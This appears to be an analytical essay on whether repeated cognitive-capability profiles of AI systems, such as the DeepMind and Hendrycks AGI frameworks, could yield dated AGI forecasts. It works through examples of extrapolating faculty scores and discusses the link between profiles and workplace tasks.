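*Levels of AGI* compares systems with skilled adults, the 2025 definition with a well-educated adult, and DeepMind's newer framework with a cross-section of adults who finished secondary school. The choice of reference group matters most for specialised tasks. Suppose one adult in 20 can program. On a programming task, a system at the 99th percentile of all adults is better than only 80% of programmers, and a system that can't program at all still matches the median adult. The choice probably matters much less for attention or everyday memory, which don't depend on professional training.

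Human level can also mean different things within one sample. The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, yet at least two people solved each task within two attempts. A system that scored 80% would do better than the average person but worse than the group's combined result. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each task, enough to show that people with no special training could solve them all, but far too few to estimate percentiles for a single task.

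Sarma and colleagues had already found that human scores for benchmarks are often poorly collected, and DeepMind's design requires much more than benchmarks usually provide. In a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on the single best performer. With 1,000 people it depends on the top ten, which is still imprecise. If each of those 1,000 people spent 20 hours on tests for the ten faculties, the study would take 20,000 hours, about eight times the total for all human attempts in METR's original time-horizon study. The organisers would also have to recruit people who don't normally volunteer for long tests, and make sure nobody used AI unless the system under test had the same help.

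Once researchers have a good sample, comparing each new system with it takes little extra work. But the sample is useful only while the tasks stay secret. If the tasks leak, researchers have to write new ones and then either test people again or show that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

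## Could cognitive profiles support a dated forecast?

Burnell and colleagues propose DeepMind's framework as a way to measure progress towards AGI, but don't use it to predict when AGI will arrive. A cognitive profile shows how one system compares with people, but not how quickly its successors will improve. To calculate a date, a forecaster would need profiles of several successive systems and a rule for deciding which profile counts as AGI. Nobody seems to have published a forecast that extrapolates scores for each faculty in this way, so the procedure and invented examples below are illustrations that don't come from Burnell and colleagues.

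### From profiles to a date

The forecast would take four steps:

1. Profile each leading system when it comes out, using the same tasks, the same human sample and the same rules about tools.
2. Estimate a trend for each of the ten faculties.
3. State an arrival rule, such as "above the human median on all ten faculties", before seeing what date it gives.
4. Carry the uncertainty in the scores and trends through to the date, and publish a range.

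These steps cover most of what Costa thinks any dated forecast needs: a stated target, a variable to plot progress against, a threshold, and links between successive versions of a test.

For the first step, researchers should keep the results for individual questions as well as the ten faculty scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment that added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, a model's overall score moved by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. A faculty's trend could similarly look flat while systems improved at some of its tasks and got worse at others.

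Suppose a system's weakest faculty is attention, where it scores at the 16th human percentile, and its successor a year later scores at the 31st. If human scores follow a bell curve, attention has improved from about one standard deviation below the average to about half of one below. The yearly gain is therefore half a standard deviation, or 15 percentile points, and a forecaster can extend either in a straight line.

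| Yearly gain | Wait for the median | Wait for the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 1.0 year | 5.7 years |
| 15 percentile points | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |

Measuring in percentile points gives a later date for the median but an earlier one for the 99th percentile, because each point near the top of a bell curve covers a larger difference in ability. The choice of scale moves the median date by about three months and the 99th-percentile date by a little over a year. The arrival rule matters more, since requiring the 99th percentile instead of the median moves the date by 3.3 years on the percentile scale and 4.7 years on the other.

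Those dates are calculated as if the two percentiles were exact. If each score has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, which here is about two to four percentile points, the 95% range for the yearly gain is 0.22 to 0.78 standard deviations. Even if today's score is exactly right, reaching the 99th percentile could take from 3.6 to 12.7 years. A third yearly profile on the same line would halve the uncertainty in the rate and narrow that range to between 4.4 and 7.8 years.

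A rule that covers all ten faculties needs the same calculation for each of them:

wait = the longest of the ten values of (threshold − current score) ÷ yearly gain

The lowest-scoring faculty isn't always the last to reach the median. A faculty at the 40th percentile that gains a tenth of a standard deviation a year takes two and a half years to reach it, while attention, which starts at the 31st percentile, takes one year.

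The forecaster also has to know whether the faculties improve together. Suppose each of the ten has a 90% chance of passing the median by 2030. If they improve independently, the chance that all ten pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they either all pass or all fall short, the chance is 90%.

Results from older models are weak evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one common pattern accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second common pattern. But a forecaster who assumed that abilities would keep rising together as closely as before would have predicted too early a date for all ten faculties to pass the median.

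### The average or the weakest faculty?

Suppose the system in the example is at the 84th percentile on the nine faculties other than attention. Its ten scores, averaged in standard deviations, put it at about the 80th percentile. If AGI means an average above the human median, this system already qualifies, and so did its predecessor. If AGI means that every faculty must be above the median, it is still a year away.

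A weakest-faculty rule fits the idea of generality better. The two stronger profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe both set a standard for all ten faculties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues similarly. On that reading, a system must match a well-educated adult across the whole profile, so GPT-5 doesn't pass, however high its average.

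The main objection to using the lowest score is that a system could improve greatly in the other nine areas without raising it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* rejects the lowest score for this reason. This is a serious fault in a measure of progress, but not in a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, because a forecaster can follow all ten trends and still require every one to cross the threshold.

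The paper's own solution is a compromise, built from a family of averages:

total = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here, s is a system's score in each domain and p determines how much strong domains can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the total eventually approaches the lowest score. The paper averages the totals for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

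These totals are sensitive to how the formula treats a score of zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero whenever p is zero or less, so the paper replaces the zero with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean (the total when p is 0) is then 16%. Using a hundredth instead would more than double that to about 39%, even though such a small difference in memory storage wouldn't affect how anyone uses the model.

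### Extending the published scores

Hendrycks and colleagues' scores come closest to repeated profiles of real systems. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At the same rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and the score would reach 100% in early 2029.

The same two models give very different dates if the forecaster extends another summary of their scores.

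| Summary of the ten domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Compromise average | 7% | 24% | Mid-2036 |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% | Never |

The three rows describe the same event, because each summary reaches 100% only when a system has full marks in every domain. Their dates differ because each summary weights the progress so far differently.

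Two points also can't show whether a straight line is the right curve. If the total kept multiplying at the rate it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would reach 100% in mid-2027. The straight-line date is also sensitive to small disagreements about grading. It would move to spring 2028 if a grader gave GPT-5 five more points, or to spring 2030 if a grader gave it five fewer.

The larger problem is that the average combines domains that improved at very different rates. The table extends each unfinished domain separately.

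| Domain | Points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points still missing | Full marks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | November 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |
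| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |

The sum of these lines is about 74% in early 2029, by which time the line through the average has already reached 100%. The sum never exceeds 77%, because 23 of the 43 missing points are in domains where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4.

Some of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also can't be repeated. Ten of the 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Another ten came from vision and hearing, which a developer can add only once. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both because it couldn't process images or sound.

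None of the dates in the table is a good prediction. A domain that gained one point might have gained two under another grader, which would double its rate, and "never" means only that the two models scored the same. But the table does show that the early 2029 date depends on gains in memory and speed, and there is no evidence of these in the scores.

A third profile would help test the two ways of extrapolating. For December 2026, the line through the average predicts a total of 74%, while the separate domain lines predict 67%. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so nobody can yet tell which prediction is closer.

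### Forecasting one gap at a time

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used the GPT-5 profile to make a dated forecast without extrapolating its total score. Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. For each domain where GPT-5 lost points, they judged whether closing the gap needed ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the one that produced today's language models.

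Khoja and Hiscott put nearly every gap in the ordinary category, often because a narrower benchmark showed fast progress. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored 44% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 71% fifteen months later, compared with a human average of 89%. They thought GPT-5's false statements were fixable because Anthropic's models already made far fewer. The evidence was weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models were barely better than chance at telling whether a video was physically possible, but they still expected ordinary engineering to produce significant improvements there.

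They thought long-term memory storage was the only gap that needed a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later reported more confidence in those dates after seeing newer models, but gave no new scores.

The 95% threshold in effect sets a minimum score for every domain. Each domain is worth ten points, so a system that scores above 95 must have more than five in each, including memory storage. With a 90% threshold, a system could pass with no long-term memory. Raising the threshold for an average score therefore makes the result depend more on the system's weakest faculty.

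The straight line through the published totals reaches 95% in about August 2028, close to Khoja's median. This agreement adds little support, because Khoja's date is based on a judgement about memory and the line doesn't account for the lack of progress on memory.

The blog post *Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion from the same profile. It argues that forecasting AGI is impossible while the score for memory storage is zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. It also distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A home robot might keep a record of which plants it watered last week without getting any better at looking after plants. If AGI requires both abilities, progress on storage alone would close only part of the gap.

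The post is right that no trend in this domain supports a dated forecast. But a score of zero doesn't show that progress is far away. GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, vision, hearing and memory storage. Within 29 months, GPT-5 scored seven points in reasoning, four in vision and six in hearing. In 2023 it would have been fair to say that this method couldn't forecast those three domains, but wrong to infer a long wait.

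A forecaster can replace the missing trend with a yearly probability of a breakthrough. At 20% a year, a breakthrough becomes more likely than not after just over three years. At 10%, it takes more than six and a half years. This produces a dated forecast, but the date comes from the forecaster's opinion about memory research, not from any measured rate of progress.

### What repeated profiles would fix

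Forecasts based on repeated profiles would still be better than most existing ones. Forecasters could all use the same target and the same human sample, and they could no longer hide a faculty that had stopped improving by predicting only a composite score. Someone who predicted AGI by 2029 would have to say how quickly memory would improve, and others could check that prediction every year, so forecasters would build up a track record before AGI arrived.

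They would not make the units equal, and the worked example shows that the choice of scale can shift the forecast date by a year even with perfect data.

A faculty's trend also ends once a system beats everyone in the human sample. This doesn't matter if systems only have to match the median, but it's a problem for stricter rules. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. Under that rule, including one unusually gifted volunteer in the sample could delay the date when a system qualifies as AGI by years.

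Sudden gains are harder to allow for. A developer might add a new kind of memory to a system and raise its memory score from the 5th percentile to the 60th in one release. Forecasters who fitted a line to earlier systems would have predicted a long wait, and if they then fitted a line through the jump, they would predict impossibly fast progress afterwards. They could include occasional jumps in their models, but they would have few past examples to estimate the frequency and size of jumps from.

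The tests will also change, and researchers will have to link each faculty's old scores to its new ones. When METR revised a single test suite, its estimated doubling time changed by a fifth, and a profile has ten scales that could shift. Under a weakest-faculty rule, a single bad link could change the forecast date.

### Do faculty scores predict real work?

A complete profile would settle whether a system matches people's cognitive abilities, but to forecast when AI could replace most office workers, a forecaster also has to show that the profile predicts how well a system does their jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their score as a measure of human-level AI, not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". Burnell and colleagues expect all ten faculties to matter for real work, but concede that researchers still have to demonstrate this.

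Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, provide part of the missing connection between AI capabilities and workplace tasks. They chose 18 cognitive capabilities, used a language model to rate how much of each capability each benchmark question requires, and inferred the profiles of six AI systems from which questions they got right. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability is to their work. They then combined the two sets of results to score how well a system suits a task.

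This method has an advantage for forecasting because employees know their own work better than they know what AI will be able to do. The demands of a job also change more slowly than AI does, so researchers could describe a job once and compare many later systems with that description.

Prunty and colleagues compare a capability to an athlete's best high jump: someone whose best jump is two metres will fail at three, however good their average is. But the suitability scores can't identify such failures, because employees rated how much each capability matters to the job, not how much of it the job requires.

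Suppose a job depends 70% on reasoning and 30% on memory, and needs at least level 3 in both. A system with reasoning at level 5 and memory at level 1 gets a weighted score of 3.8 but can't do the job. A system at level 3.5 in both can do the job, even though its score is lower. To predict when AI will be able to do the job, a forecaster needs to know the minimum levels. Measuring them would mean rating the demands of many individual pieces of work, which Prunty and colleagues think is rarely practical.

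They present their scores as a way to choose which uses of AI to try first, not as a replacement for trying them. They also checked the profiling method on simulated agents. It could recover the agents' capabilities, but that is not evidence that the suitability scores predict success at work.

Reynolds explains why separate successes may not provide that evidence. One study might show that a legal benchmark predicts how well a model answers new questions of the same kind. Another might show that lawyers at one firm write good memos when they use an AI product and check its output. Both findings could be correct even if the benchmark doesn't predict the quality of the memos, because the product includes software besides the model and the lawyers catch some of the product's mistakes.

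Tests designed for people can even rank AI systems in the wrong order. Reynolds cites research in which models' scores on human psychological questionnaires didn't match their behavior in related tasks. Models that scored as more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to behave less so in the tasks. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, not abilities, so the finding is a reason for caution about cognitive profiles more than direct evidence against them.

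In a direct test, researchers would profile many systems, use the profiles to predict each system's results on real assignments, and record the predictions before running the assignments. They would also make predictions from a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the profiles predicted no better than the single score, they would still be useful for finding weaknesses, but they would add nothing to a forecast of when AI can do a job. The study would need far more than ten systems to separate the effects of ten faculties, and several models from one company might count for little more than one because they share data and training methods. It would also have to include systems released after the researchers had fixed their method, since forecasts are about later systems.

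Until someone runs such a test, forecasters have good reason to pair profiles with measures of what AI does in practice. Costa identifies 16 kinds of measurement, including field experiments, and finds that none can replace the others. Sarma and colleagues also prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive measure. They suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes weeks-long software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

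Disagreements between the measures would be informative. If systems with poor memory scores completed month-long jobs, then either written notes adequately replaced memory or the jobs needed less of it than expected. If a system passed the median on every faculty but companies gained little from it, the profile might omit an important ability, or companies might be slow to adopt AI. A field experiment that gives the system to workers who are ready to use it could help separate the last two explanations.

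Measures of AI's effect on research are also relevant to how fast the profile will change. If AI is doubling the pace of AI development, projecting each faculty forward at its past rate of improvement could give dates that are too late. But METR's estimate for Anthropic came from well-specified tasks, and a company could double its progress on those without improving its models' long-term memory. Repeated profiles would show whether the weakest faculties were also improving faster.
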